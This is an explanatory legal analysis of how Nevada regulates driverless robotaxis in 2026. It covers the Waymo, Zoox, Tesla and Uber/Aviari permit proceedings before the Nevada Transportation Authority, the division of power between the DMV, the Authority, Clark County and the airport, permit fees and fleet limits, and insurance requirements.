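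Zoox's history is the critics' best evidence, although that dispute was about equipment, not driving. Zoox certified its own car, and federal inspectors found that it did not comply. They could do so because the federal standards are specific enough to check a car against. Nevada's requirement that a car be "capable" of obeying traffic law is much vaguer, so an overconfident certification would be harder to disprove. A DMV road test would not solve this, and it would be more useful to require companies to submit their driving records or have an independent engineer review their safety evidence. Because of the 2017 limit on DMV rules, the Legislature would probably have to act first.

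A working group of the state's traffic safety committee began examining Nevada's autonomous vehicle program and laws in January 2026. The group wants to clarify the process and each party's responsibilities, according to the Nevada DMV. Federal standards may have a larger effect in the long run. NHTSA has begun developing what it describes as the world's first performance standards for autonomous vehicles, and Axios reports that the work will take about three years. If these become binding safety standards, manufacturers will have to certify on the federal label that new cars meet them, and Nevada's registration rule will then cover driving performance without a change to state law.

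## The state permit to carry paying passengers

A Nevada DMV certificate lets a driverless car use the road, but selling rides in it also requires a network company permit from the Authority. Waymo applied for that permit on June 8, 2026. The Authority's commissioners approved the application on August 20, and Waymo opened to the public 25 days later.

### What "for compensation" means

Chapter 706B of the Nevada Revised Statutes defines a network company as an entity that, "for compensation, connects a passenger to a fully ..." that can provide transportation services. Those services involve carrying passengers between points they choose, and last from when the company accepts a request until everyone has left the car. A network company "shall not engage in business" in Nevada without a valid permit.

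Under this definition, a network company does not have to own, build or program the cars. A firm whose app sends riders to another firm's robotaxis is a network company if it earns money by doing so. A firm that supplies the cars but never deals with passengers might not be one.

The chapter does not define "compensation" or specify who must pay it. It also uses a narrower word, "fare". A permit holder "may charge a fare", and its receipts must itemize the fare "if any", so the Legislature evidently expected some network companies to carry people who pay nothing. If a casino paid Waymo a monthly sum to bring guests to its door, Waymo would receive compensation even though no guest paid, and it would very likely need a permit.

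It is less clear whether a company that takes no money from anyone carries passengers "for compensation." A lawyer could argue that the publicity and driving data it gains are compensation, but then the phrase would exclude almost no robotaxi service, since hardly any company runs one without expecting some benefit.

### Waymo's employees and Zoox's free riders

Waymo began driverless rides for its employees in Las Vegas in July, while its application was pending. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) for August 20 includes a draft order recounting the application's history. The order mentions no interim permit, although the matching order for Tesla mentions one, so Waymo seems to have had the DMV's certification in July but no permission from the Authority.

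That was lawful as long as nobody paid for the rides. The employees' wages make no difference, because that money goes from the company to the passenger. If Waymo had charged its employees even a dollar a trip, it would have needed the permit, because the chapter has no exception for employees or small payments. Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* also described the permit as what allowed Waymo to charge.

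Zoox had a permit even though it carried members of the public for free. It applied to use up to 100 vehicles, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025). On June 18, 2025, the Authority (2025) gave it an interim permit, AVNC 001, for passenger service "as free rides only" with up to 65 vehicles. An Authority spokeswoman told the Review-Journal that August that a permit for paid rides would follow once Zoox submitted several outstanding items.

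The Authority amended the permit in July 2026 to allow fares and 100 vehicles (Gioino, 2026, *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits*). Zoox still had to wait for federal clearance and started charging on August 10.

Zoox had a permit for free rides even though a company that receives no compensation falls outside the definition. The Authority may read "compensation" broadly. A simpler explanation is that Zoox had already applied to sell rides, and the Authority can regulate network companies that "operate or wish to operate" in Nevada. An interim permit let the Authority supervise the cars in the meantime. Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) described the free rides as part of testing, which also suggests that Zoox was preparing to sell rides. Zoox's permit is therefore weak evidence that every free public service needs one.

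### Docket 26-06007

According to Justia's copy of the state regulation, an applicant must describe its service, rates and technology, and the experience of the people who will run the business. It must also file corporate papers, a state business license and the $1.5 million insurance policy that chapter 706B requires. The regulation does not require a crash record. The Authority may request any other information it needs for "a full understanding of the application", but it cannot require confidential information.

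The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) for Waymo, dated June 16, gave the public until July 16 to file protests. Waymo wanted to run up to 1,000 cars in Clark County during its first 12 months, with service to Harry Reid International Airport and the smaller Henderson Executive Airport.

The commissioners' unanimous vote on August 20 did not immediately give Waymo a permit. Under the draft order, the Authority's deputy commissioner could issue permit AVNC 003 only after Waymo met a list of conditions. A statement from the Nevada Department of Business and Industry the next day also described the permits as still to come. Neither document gives a date of issue. If Waymo charged riders from the first day of public service, the permit must have been issued in the 25 days between the vote and the launch.

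### The taxi companies' objections

On the last day for protests, a group of taxi companies that runs more than 1,000 taxis in Clark County, and includes Nevada Yellow Cab, asked to join the case as a party. In its petition, which is in the Nevada Transportation Authority's meeting papers, the group compared the county's roughly 3,530 authorized taxis with the combined 6,000 robotaxis that Waymo and Tesla were seeking. Nevada limits the number of taxis and fixes their fares. The companies argued that exempting robotaxis from both rules would put a "State-sponsored thumb on the competitive scales".

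They also complained about secrecy. They had requested Waymo's application on June 30 and received a copy on July 14, two days before the deadline, with whole pages blacked out. They could not tell from it where Waymo meant to operate or how it would set prices. Waymo replied that it had redacted only narrow portions and had not withheld any entire exhibit.

On safety, the petition cited Waymo's recall of nearly 3,900 cars after some drove into closed highway work zones, Waymo cars getting stuck in July 4 crowds in San Francisco, and a federal demand for information about robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. The taxi companies wanted a chance to test Waymo's claims before the Authority acted on them. They did not accuse Waymo of misrepresenting its safety record.

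In an answer filed on July 23, Waymo mainly argued that the companies had used the wrong procedure. At that stage, chapter 706B and its regulations allow outsiders to file a protest, and a protester may ask to become a party only if the Authority holds a hearing. Waymo added that the Legislature had barred the Authority from applying chapter 706, the source of the taxi limits, to network companies. It also pointed out that taxis already have some protection, since robotaxis generally may not wait within 50 feet of a taxi stand. Waymo denied being in "the same on-demand taxi market", which is hard to believe because a visitor who rides in a Waymo from the Bellagio to Allegiant Stadium doesn't need a taxi for that trip.

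The Authority's chairman, Vaughn Hartung, denied the petition on July 28. He was willing to treat it as a protest despite its title, but found that it raised no objection the Authority could lawfully consider. The economic arguments depended on chapter 706. Hartung had read the unredacted application the day before and found the redactions proper. He ruled that the incidents in other states could not be considered because neither the statute nor its regulations made "the historical safety performance of an applicant's automated driving system" a criterion for issuing a permit.

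That ruling fits the text of chapter 706B, which also bars the Authority from regulating matters that chapter 482A covers. Hartung noted that a company must inspect its cars before using them, and that the Authority can suspend or revoke a permit later. But the DMV relies on self-certification, so neither agency has to consider how well a company's robotaxis have driven elsewhere before they carry paying passengers in Nevada.

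The Authority had added to the confusion over which chapter applied. Its 2025 notice for Zoox cited NRS 706.151, part of chapter 706, as the source of its jurisdiction. Hartung later held that the Authority could not apply that section to Waymo. The 2025 citation was probably left over from a standard form, and the 2026 notices cite chapter 706B instead.

Tesla's application drew similar objections. Commissioner Louis Csoka rejected a petition from the taxi companies and another from a limousine trade group that had arrived 16 days late. Two members of the public also wrote in, both worried about drivers' jobs. One of them, Robert McGaha, wanted Tesla to prove that Nevada needed another robotaxi service and to release its crash data. He cited Waymo's published safety studies as a better example. Ordinary limousine companies need a certificate of "public convenience and necessity", but a network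 company doesn't have to show that the public needs its cars.

When Uber's subsidiary Aviari applied, the taxi companies filed a protest as well as a petition. They had clearly adapted the petition from earlier ones, since they still objected in one heading that the Authority had not produced Tesla's application. Both filings arrived on August 13, and the draft order for Aviari mentions neither. The commissioners approved the application a week later.

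### The duty to issue a permit within 30 days

Under NRS 706B.130, the Authority "shall" issue a permit within 30 days "upon receipt of a completed application" and its own determination that the applicant meets the requirements. Because "shall" makes this mandatory, the commissioners cannot turn away a qualified company on the grounds that Las Vegas has enough robotaxis.

The Authority's 30-day deadline starts only once it has a complete application and has found that the applicant qualifies, so the 73 days between Waymo's filing and the vote do not mean the Authority missed it. If the 30 days started at filing, the time allowed for protests would make the deadline impossible to meet. Waymo's protest period began eight days after it applied and lasted 30 days.

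The statute sets no deadline for the finding, but the regulation gives the Authority 10 business days to notify an applicant of anything missing. The applicant then has 15 working days to supply it or risk dismissal. Aviari's application took 41 days from filing to approval. Zoox waited about a year and a half after its public notice for permission to charge fares, partly because its own paperwork was unfinished.

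It is less clear how the 30-day duty applies after a conditional approval like Waymo's. If the vote on August 20 was the finding, the Authority had until September 19 to issue the permit. But the draft order gave Waymo 120 days to meet the conditions, or until December 18 if the order took effect on the day of the vote, so Waymo could qualify for the permit long after the 30 days had passed.

The two periods are compatible if the finding becomes final only when staff confirm that the company has met the conditions. This reading is more sensible because the Authority might otherwise have to give a permit to a company that had not yet inspected its cars. Waymo launched within 30 days of the vote, so its case doesn't show which reading is correct.

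### Fees and fleet limits

The application fee depends on how many cars a company wants to use during its first 12 months.

| Cars in the first 12 months | Application fee | Applicants seeking this number |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | $6,000 | Zoox |
| Up to 500 | $30,000 | None |
| Up to 1,000 | $60,000 | Waymo, Aviari |
| Up to 2,500 | $150,000 | None |
| Up to 5,000 | $300,000 | Tesla |
| Up to 7,000 | $420,000 | None |
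| More than 7,000 | $500,000 | None |

A company with the most cars its fee tier allows pays $60 a car, except in the top tier, which has no maximum. A company slightly over a limit pays much more per car. For a fleet of 101 cars, the fee is $30,000, or nearly $300 a car. The fee is nonrefundable, so a company that overestimates its fleet loses the difference. Nonprofit services solely for elderly and disabled people pay $200.

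Permit holders also pay a yearly assessment, which the Authority calculates from their gross operating revenue in Nevada. The Authority must spend the money on regulating network companies. The assessment applies from the year after the permit is issued, so Waymo's should begin with 2027.

Waymo's limit of 1,000 cars is based on its application fee, not on a judgment about how many robotaxis Las Vegas can safely handle. The Nevada Administrative Code's *Issuance of permit* (2018) requires each permit to note the limit, if any, "based on the application fee paid". Waymo asked for 1,000 cars, which carries a $60,000 fee, and the draft order repeated the number. An applicant that paid $500,000 would apparently have no limit, which would be unlikely if the regulator were using fleet size to control risk.

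Tesla's permit also suggests that the limits don't reflect confidence in each company's driving. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) for Tesla shows that the company asked for 5,000 cars, and the commissioners approved that number. According to press reports that the taxi companies cited, Tesla had only about 20 cars carrying passengers without a safety driver, all in Texas. Waymo had far more driverless experience but received a fifth of Tesla's allowance.

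The interim permits look more like caution. Neither Zoox's limit of 65 cars nor the limit of 10 that Tesla received on July 27 matches a step in the fee schedule, and Tesla's interim permit also restricted where and how fast its cars could drive. Gioino suggests that the Authority was using Zoox's gradual expansion as a template, which may explain Tesla's starting number. But the commissioners approved the full 5,000 cars 24 days later, without making Tesla expand in stages as Zoox had.

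It is also unclear which cars count toward the limit of 1,000. The fee schedule covers cars that a company uses "cumulatively" during the first 12 months, while the draft order limits "the number of vehicles in the carrier's fleet". If Waymo ran 900 cars and replaced 200 Jaguars with 200 Ojais, its fleet would still be 900, within the order's limit, but it would have used 1,100 cars over the year. The order's count probably applies in practice, since the order contains the restriction that Waymo has to follow. Neither document explains what happens after the first 12 months. With a few dozen cars at launch, Waymo was well under the limit by either count.

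### Tesla, Aviari and the figure of 8,000

The August 20 approvals allow 5,000 cars for Tesla, 1,000 for Waymo and 1,000 for Aviari, for a total of 7,000. TechCrunch's *Tesla, Uber, and Waymo all get the OK* (2026) put the total at up to 8,000. Including Zoox's permit would bring the total only to 7,100. The higher figure may come from counting Uber and Aviari as separate companies with 1,000 cars each. The draft order for Aviari identifies it as a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber Technologies, so there is only one allowance.

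The companies may never reach these maximums. Tesla told the commissioners that it would be "extremely happy" to have 2,500 cars in Nevada by 2027, Engadget reported. An application for that many would have cost half as much. The draft order authorizes service only in Clark County, although Engadget relayed a report that Tesla could operate anywhere in the state if it notified the Authority.

Aviari's case shows why a network company is defined by connecting passengers with cars. Uber planned to offer rides in cars from Zoox and Motional, and chapter 706B allows a network company to work with other authorized carriers. When an Uber customer requests a Motional car, Uber's side of the business makes the connection and needs the permit. The fleet limits are harder to apply because Zoox has its own allowance of 100 cars, and the draft order for Aviari does not specify whether a Zoox car on an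 Uber trip counts toward Zoox's allowance, Aviari's or both.

### The conditions on Waymo's approval

The draft order listed what Waymo had to do before it could receive its permit:

- Report any material change in the facts behind the Authority's assessment of its operational or financial fitness.
- Provide an affidavit and an annual inspection report for each car.
- File its rates before offering rides to the public.
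- Notify the Authority when its customer app was complete, so that staff could check it against the law.
- Pay any outstanding fees.

Waymo is responsible for inspecting its cars. Chapter 706B requires a network company to inspect each car, or have it inspected, before its first trip and at least once a year after that. The inspection must ensure that the car functions properly and safely under chapter 482A and federal law. Waymo therefore certifies the model to the DMV and then vouches for each car to the Authority.

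At the August meeting, the commissioners also required all three companies to give first responders in their service areas a 24-hour emergency contact, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry. If an empty robotaxi blocks a fire engine at night, firefighters have no driver to tell to move, so they have to reach someone at the company. Tesla told the commissioners that it was also working with law enforcement on a five-minute instructional video for first responders.

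Under the final approvals, a company needs the Authority's permission before it changes its operational design domain, service boundary or operating parameters. Waymo would therefore need permission to extend its service north to Fremont Street.

The department's statement and the draft order describe the 120-day deadline differently. Under the draft, a company had 120 days from the order to meet the conditions, after which the deputy commissioner could cancel the approval. Under the department's statement, companies must start operating within 120 days of receiving their permits. The commissioners may have changed the deadline at the meeting, or the department may have summarized it loosely. Waymo met the deadline under both versions by opening on September 14.

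### What Waymo owes its riders

Chapter 706B regulates how a network company presents its prices but leaves the amounts mostly to the company. Waymo must publish its rates and how it calculates fares on its website or in its app, and it must offer each rider an estimate before they get in. It must also file its rates with the Authority, but the chapter does not require the Authority to approve them. Waymo could triple its fares after a Raiders game if its published method allowed it. The Authority may cap fares by regulation only during an emergency. Riders must pay electronically because network companies cannot accept cash.

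Waymo must also give the rider the car's license plate number before the rider gets in. The company may not deceive riders about their destination. Within a reasonable time after the trip, it must send an electronic receipt that shows the start and end points, the total time and distance, and an itemized fare.

Under chapter 706B, Waymo must let riders indicate that they need a wheelchair-accessible car, and it cannot charge them more because of a disability. But if it has no suitable car, it only has to direct the rider to another provider that does, "if available". Waymo could therefore comply by giving a rider whose wheelchair doesn't fold a referral instead of a ride. The company must also adopt a policy against discrimination based on race, color, national origin, religion, age, disability, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity or expression.

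Waymo may not disclose a passenger's personally identifiable information unless the passenger consents, the law requires it, or the company decides that disclosure is necessary to enforce its terms of use. The last exception gives Waymo considerable discretion, since it writes the terms and decides when enforcing them requires disclosure. The rule covers only passengers who "received services", so it does not protect pedestrians whom Waymo's cameras record on the Strip, although other privacy laws might.

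The chapter requires Waymo to have a system for handling rider complaints during normal business hours. Waymo must also give the Authority's contact details on its website or in its app, so that riders can complain to the regulator directly.

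## What the state, the county and the airport may each require

Nevada regulates robotaxis almost entirely at the state level. Only the Nevada DMV may regulate the driving technology, and the Authority regulates the passenger business. Local governments can require very little because state law pre-empts them, meaning it bars them from making most rules of their own on robotaxis. Airports are the main exception, so Waymo needed Clark County's permission to pick up passengers at Harry Reid.

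### The line between the DMV and the Authority

Two sections of the 2017 act divide regulatory power between the Nevada DMV and the Nevada Transportation Authority. Under NRS 482A.110, only the DMV may impose a requirement "relating to the technology of an automated driving system or autonomous vehicle", and such a requirement from any other government body is void. NRS 706B.080, in the chapter on autonomous vehicle network companies, adds that the Authority's regulations must not conflict with or "regulate any matter described in chapter 482A".

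NRS 482A.110 applies to any requirement that concerns technology, including a condition in a single permit. NRS 706B.080 restricts only regulations, but it covers more subjects, since chapter 482A also deals with matters such as insurance for testing. The Authority could argue that a condition in one company's permit is not a regulation, though that argument is weaker for a condition it attaches to every permit.

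Neither section defines "technology". A rule on the number of cameras clearly concerns technology, unlike a rule on receipts. Limits on speed, area and weather are harder to classify because they restrict the service but also describe what the software can do.

On August 14, 2026, Nevada Transportation Authority chairman Vaughn Hartung rejected the taxi companies' protest and petition against Uber's subsidiary Aviari, a day after they arrived. His order, in the Authority's meeting papers, is the most direct official reading of the law. It identifies the DMV, "not the Authority", as the agency that may impose requirements on driving technology. But the taxi companies had relied on incidents involving Waymo and Tesla rather than Aviari, so Hartung did not have to decide whether the Authority may limit a permit holder's own speed or area.

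Three weeks earlier, Waymo had described the division more loosely, telling the Authority that the agency already oversaw Waymo's safety certifications "alongside" the DMV. Waymo had an interest in making the state's oversight sound thorough, because it was arguing that the taxi companies had nothing useful to add.

### Tesla's interim permit

On July 27, less than three weeks before Hartung's order, the Authority gave Tesla an interim permit with conditions that came close to regulating technology. Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, lists them:

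- Tesla could use no more than 10 cars, in a mapped part of the Strip corridor that the Authority had to approve.
- It could not carry passengers on roads with speed limits above 45 mph.
- It had to provide "appropriate human supervision" under SAE standards.
- It could not pick up passengers at Harry Reid, or within a quarter mile of it, without permission from the airport operator and other authorities.
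- It had to mark each car "Robotaxi" and tell riders before each trip that the car was driverless.
- It had to report crashes, security incidents, system failures and disabled cars to the Authority within five working days.

The fleet limit, the marking and the notice to riders concern the passenger business, so they are probably valid under either section. An Authority spokesperson told Gioino that the 10-car limit was interim, pending a decision on the full application.

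Reports differ on the speed condition. Gioino and Electrek's *Nevada caps Tesla’s Vegas ‘Robotaxi’ fleet at 10* describe a 45 mph limit on the cars, while Popa's fuller account describes a ban on roads with higher limits. The difference matters legally because keeping a service off Interstate 15 resembles an ordinary limit on where a carrier may operate, while capping the car's speed would control how its software drives. Popa's version is more specific and probably closer to the order. But NRS 482A.046 lists both "types of roadways" and "ranges of speed" as parts of an operational design domain, so Tesla could have argued that either limit was the DMV's to set.

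Human supervision is the hardest condition to defend. Chapter 482A allows a fully autonomous vehicle to run with nobody aboard, and requiring a person in the car would take that permission away. The condition also raises a jurisdictional problem, because chapter 706B covers only SAE levels 4 and 5. If Tesla's cars needed someone to watch the road, they would be at level 2, and the Authority would have issued a robotaxi permit for cars that did not meet the legal definition.

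The condition makes more sense if remote staff monitoring the fleet counted as "appropriate" supervision. Gioino saw the condition as a step back from Tesla's practice in Austin, where the company had offered some rides without a safety monitor in the car since January.

The Authority's best defense is that the permit was temporary. Chapter 706B does not mention interim permits, and this one let Tesla start before the Authority had finished reviewing its application. But NRS 482A.110 has no exception for temporary requirements, or for those a company accepts in return for an early start. Tesla soon had little reason to challenge the requirements, because the August 20 approval replaced the interim order, according to EVwire.

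### Changes to the operational design domain

The final approvals raise the same problem by barring companies from changing their operational design domain or service boundary without the Nevada Transportation Authority's permission. The Authority's earlier *Order and Permit* (2025) also allowed Zoox to carry passengers only "within the specified Operational Design Domain".

A company could object that the Authority has no power to regulate its domain. Chapter 482A defines the term as a description of where a system "is designed to properly operate", which makes it a matter described in that chapter and arguably a feature of the technology. Chapter 706B also seems to take the domain as fixed. Network companies may not take needlessly expensive routes, but the Authority cannot penalize them when a car acts within its domain or technological capabilities. A car not designed for freeways, for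 example, may take surface streets to the airport even if the fare is higher.

The Authority could answer that it is only keeping the permit accurate. The company designs the system and proposes the domain, and the permit then authorizes the service the company described. Chapter 706B lets the Authority regulate network companies and enforce the terms of their permits, which would be hard to do if a company could change its service without asking.

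Which reading is stronger depends on what the company wants to change. If Waymo wants to extend its service to Fremont Street, where its software can already drive, only the service boundary changes, and reviewing that change is close to ordinary carrier regulation. Waymo might still point out that NRS 706B.130 provides for a permit to operate "in this State" and does not mention smaller areas.

If Waymo updated its software to carry passengers in heavier rain and the Authority refused to approve the change because it doubted the update, the Authority would be judging the technology, which Hartung's order assigned to the DMV. The DMV could not set its own rain limit either, because the 2017 law bars it from adding requirements. The approval rule is therefore easier to defend for geography than for weather or speed.

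### Local pre-emption

NRS 706B.290 bars local governments from imposing taxes or fees on a network company that is operating within its permit. They also may not require a local certificate, license or permit for the service, or impose any other requirement that does not apply to everyone who drives in the area.

The section makes exceptions for an ordinary business license, airports and three taxes named elsewhere in state law. The table shows how the section applies to measures Clark County might consider.

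| Possible county measure | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Close the Strip to all traffic for a race | Allowed, because it applies to every driver |
| Require the same business license as other companies | Allowed by an express exception |
| Charge robotaxis 25 cents a trip to pay for roads | Barred as a fee |
| Require a county robotaxi permit | Barred as a local permit |
| Keep robotaxis off the Strip on New Year's Eve | Barred, because other drivers could still use it |
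| Make taxis, Uber drivers and robotaxis all use marked pickup bays | Probably barred for robotaxis, because it does not cover private drivers |

The section requires a rule to apply to "all persons who operate a motor vehicle" in the area, so, as the last case shows, treating robotaxis the same as taxis is not enough. The county could forbid everyone to stop in a traffic lane, and Waymo would have to obey, because chapter 706B does not exempt network companies from laws on operating a vehicle.

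NRS 482A.110 also prohibits local governments from imposing any tax, fee or "other requirement" on an autonomous vehicle or the person who operates it. This ban has no exception for business licenses, airports or rules that apply to all drivers. The exceptions in NRS 706B.290 begin with "Nothing in this section", so they do not expressly limit the ban in chapter 482A.

The second ban, read literally, would stop a county-owned airport from charging Waymo for pickups and might free robotaxis from county parking rules. The Legislature almost certainly did not intend this, because it passed both sections in the same act and this reading would make the detailed exceptions in the other section pointless. A company could still rely on the literal wording to challenge an airport fee.

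The second ban, in chapter 482A, matters when a company has no valid permit from the Authority, because the limits on local taxes, fees and permits in NRS 706B.290 protect only permit holders. Waymo apparently had no permit in July, when its employees began riding without specialists aboard, but chapter 482A would still have barred the county from charging for those trips.

Waymo therefore has few possible local obligations. Clark County can require a business license because it governs nearly all of the service area, but it is unclear whether Waymo has one. The City of Las Vegas could require its own license if Waymo did business within city limits. McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* describes the service area as including downtown, but the boundary Waymo published stops at Sahara Avenue. Neither government could use a business license to examine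 how Waymo's cars drive, because each must license Waymo on the same terms as other businesses.

### Clark County's complaint

The day before the Authority's August vote, Gioino reported a Clark County spokesperson's complaint that the county does not authorize robotaxis but is "directly impacted by" them. They affected the fire department, the business license department and Harry Reid airport, among others. The county was still working out "how best to facilitate these types of operations".

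Tesla did not respond to Gioino's request for comment. The state does not seem to have answered the county directly. The 24-hour emergency contact that the commissioners required in August helps once a car is in the way, but it gives the county no say in where robotaxis operate or how many there are.

The fire department has good reason for concern. According to the taxi companies' petition, the head of NHTSA said in July that emergency scenes are not rare. If an empty robotaxi blocks a fire station in Paradise, the county can call the company and enforce the same traffic laws it applies to any driver. The county cannot charge robotaxi companies a special fee for firefighters' training or require the companies' staff to attend it.

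The county could have submitted written comments on Waymo's application, but objections about traffic or emergency response would probably have failed for the same reason the taxi companies' objections did.

The case for pre-emption is reasonable. The Las Vegas area has several local governments, and a short ride can cross from one to another, so separate permits, fees and pickup rules would be a nuisance for companies and confusing for riders. That is a reason to have one set of rules, but not to leave the county out when the state writes them. The Legislature could give the county a formal role in the Authority's review without letting it issue its own permits.

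### Access to Harry Reid International Airport

The county has much more power at the airport it owns. Under NRS 706B.290, an airport may require a network company to obtain a permit, pay a fee and meet "any other requirement to operate at the airport". The area the Authority approved in August includes Harry Reid, but the Nevada Department of Business and Industry said that no company could serve the airport until the Clark County Department of Aviation authorized it.

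Zoox was the first driverless company authorized to serve the Las Vegas airport, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*. FOX Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* reported that riders could book trips between the airport and the Strip from September 3. Zoox had spent several months testing and mapping around the airport while it worked with the aviation department to meet the requirements.

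James Chrisley, the county's aviation director, called the launch a chance to "help shape" how new technology fits into "a complex airport environment", according to Electronics360's *Zoox robotaxi deployment begins in Las Vegas* (2026). He sounded warmer than the county had in its complaint two weeks earlier. One likely reason is that the county can set terms at the airport before the cars arrive.

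Waymo followed on October 21. Its *Announcements* page lists pickups and drop-offs at Terminals 1 and 3, with access for "a limited number of riders" at first and for everyone later. McCarthy reported that cars would pick up passengers in designated autonomous vehicle zones on the ground level of both terminals and could take them anywhere in the service area. Neither source gives an airport fee, so it is unclear what Waymo pays for access, if anything.

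Waymo's announcements do not list any service at Henderson Executive Airport, which its application to the Nevada Transportation Authority also covered.

The phrase "any other requirement" is broad, but NRS 482A.110 may limit it. An airport can decide where a robotaxi waits, how long it stays and what it pays. If the airport required a particular kind of sensor, Waymo could argue that only the DMV may regulate technology. A requirement to complete test trips through the terminals is harder to classify. The airport could defend it as a check on whether a company can use the pickup areas without blocking them, but the trips would also test the software.

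The airport's power covers operations "at the airport" and probably stops at its boundary. Tesla's interim permit went further, banning pickups within a quarter mile of Harry Reid unless the airport operator and other authorities agreed. The Authority had in effect extended the airport's control over Tesla to nearby streets and hotels, which the airport could not have done alone under NRS 706B.290.

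### Allegiant Stadium and private driveways

Property owners control the pickup areas on their land, and pre-emption restricts only governments. A casino can therefore turn robotaxis away from its driveway, charge them to use it, or admit Waymo but not Zoox. Waymo's permit to sell rides does not oblige a hotel to let the cars in.

A company can arrange access by contract, as Waymo did at Allegiant Stadium. In August, Waymo (2026) announced a partnership that gives its riders a dedicated pickup and drop-off area there, with signs to guide them, for games, concerts and other major events. Waymo did not mention any local permit or what it was paying.

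The Las Vegas Stadium Authority, a public body, owns the stadium, and a company affiliated with the Raiders runs it. A voluntary deal with the operator is an ordinary commercial arrangement. But if the authority imposed a fee on robotaxis, Waymo could object under NRS 706B.290, which has an exception for airports but not for stadiums.

For a ride from the Bellagio's driveway to the stadium, Waymo needs permission to use the property at both ends. Chapter 482A sets the conditions for operating the car on the public roads in between. Those conditions may not apply on a driveway that has not been dedicated to a public authority, because it is not a "highway" under that chapter. The Authority's rules apply throughout the trip.

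Because of the 50-foot rule around taxi stands, a resort with a taxi line at its main entrance may have to put its robotaxi pickup area at another door.

### Changing who may regulate robotaxis

In August, Kristopher Sanchez, whose department includes the Authority, supported a review of the rules but named no specific change. The Authority can revise its own regulations, for example to explain which changes to a service need approval. It cannot take over regulation of driving technology from the DMV or give Clark County the power to charge fees, because both would require new legislation.

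The Legislature's next regular session begins in February 2027. The failed 2025 bill concerned human operators in heavy vehicles, not which government may regulate robotaxis.

The taxi companies have reason to seek changes to the law in 2027. Waymo told the Authority in July that their arguments about competition were "more properly addressed by the Nevada Legislature", and Hartung also attributed the unequal treatment of taxis and robotaxis to the statute. The companies could ask lawmakers to limit robotaxi numbers or loosen the limits on taxis. They could also enter the robotaxi business. Chapter 706B allows a regulated carrier to hold a network company permit and combine the two services if it follows the rules for both.

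Congress could override much of this by setting national rules for automated driving. If federal standards for operating autonomous vehicles exist, NRS 482A.080(3) already allows a car to run "with a human operator" as long as it can comply with those standards and with Nevada traffic law. The subsection does not mention cars with nobody aboard, so the Legislature might have to amend it before Waymo could rely on it.

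## Insurance requirements

A company must show $5 million in insurance or other security before it tests autonomous vehicles in Nevada. A network company must carry at least $1.5 million in coverage for any one crash while it is providing transportation services, which begin when it accepts a ride request. A robotaxi that is neither testing nor providing these services, such as an empty car waiting for its next customer, needs only the same insurance as any other Nevada car.

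### The $5 million for testing

The current text of NRS 482A.060 requires a company to show financial coverage before it begins testing on a Nevada highway. The company can give the Nevada DMV proof of acceptable insurance or self-insurance, deposit cash, post a surety bond (another firm's promise to pay) or provide some other acceptable security. Nevada DMV (2024) lets a company reach the required total by combining general and auto liability policies with an umbrella policy, which pays once another policy runs out.

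The sum dates from the carmakers' 2013 bill. The DMV's own rules had set the bond at $1 million, which the carmakers' representative, Alfredo Alonso, called too low, according to the Nevada Legislature's minutes of the March hearing. Alonso wanted the larger bond, which California and Florida already required, to keep garage hobbyists off the road. He also said that, to his knowledge, nobody yet sold insurance for these cars, although Farmers was considering it, so the bond would provide "a pot of money" if one crashed.

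That explains why the testing figure is high, but not why it is higher than the passenger figure, which did not exist until 2017. The two requirements also work differently. In May 2013, a legislator asked whether a company with 50 test cars would need a bond for each. According to the Nevada Legislature's minutes, Alonso answered that one bond would cover them all, and that nobody would test more than "a couple" at a time anyway. The $1.5 million passenger requirement applies separately to each crash. A company with four bad crashes could need $6 million in coverage under the passenger rule, while a single $5 million bond might have to pay for all four under the testing rule.

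The statute doesn't specify how an injured person would claim against a deposit or bond. It requires a company to "maintain" a surety bond, but a company that uses insurance only has to submit proof before testing starts. Companies also use the DMV's form for renewals, so the department can check then that the policy is still in force.

### The $1.5 million for passenger trips

Section 706B.300 of the Nevada Revised Statutes requires insurance for "bodily injury to or death of one or more persons" and damage to other people's property. This includes injuries to passengers, so a rider hurt in a Waymo shares the same $1.5 million with anyone hurt outside it. The network company must carry the insurance even if another firm owns the car. For example, Uber's subsidiary Aviari must carry it when it sends a customer a Motional car.

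The figure almost certainly came from Nevada's ride-hailing rules. In 2017 the state required $1.5 million in insurance coverage for an Uber or Lyft trip, and the Nevada Legislature's *AB69* (2017) described its rules for autonomous-vehicle network companies as "generally consistent" with those for ride-hailing companies.

The regulations for chapter 706B of the Nevada Revised Statutes require the policy an applicant files to name the Authority as an additional insured. This normally protects the Authority if someone sues it over a Waymo crash, but does not increase what a victim can collect. The statute allows self-insurance that meets the Authority's criteria, though a self-insured company would have no ordinary policy to file. The Authority would probably handle such an applicant by waiving the requirement, which the regulations allow for good cause.

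A permit holder has 30 days to report a change in its insurance. A lapse would break the law immediately, but the Authority might not learn of it for a month.

A company that both tests cars and sells rides has to meet both requirements, because neither statute exempts a company that has met the other. One large policy could probably satisfy both if it covered testing and paid rides and came from an insurer that each agency accepted. A $5 million cash deposit would not satisfy chapter 706B, which requires insurance or self-insurance. Waymo was probably subject to both requirements in September 2026, when it had a permit to carry passengers and apparently still had a car on testing plates.

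### The same crash at three moments

Suppose a Waymo runs a red light on Flamingo Road and hits another car. The other driver's injuries come to $1.3 million, her passenger's come to $500,000, and the damage to her car is $30,000, or $1.83 million in all. Suppose also that Waymo is legally responsible for all of it and carries only the minimum insurance.

| What the Waymo was doing | Requirement that applies | Minimum available | Loss above the minimum |
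|---|---|---|---|
| Test drive | $5 million before testing | $5 million, if earlier crashes have not used it up | None |
| Trip with a passenger aboard | $1.5 million per crash | $1.5 million | $330,000 |
| Waiting empty for a request | Ordinary Nevada minimum | $70,000 | $1.76 million |

NRS 485.185 sets the ordinary minimum at $25,000 for one person's injuries, $50,000 for all injuries in a crash and $20,000 for property damage. In the last row, the driver and her passenger would each get $25,000, and the car's owner would get $20,000.

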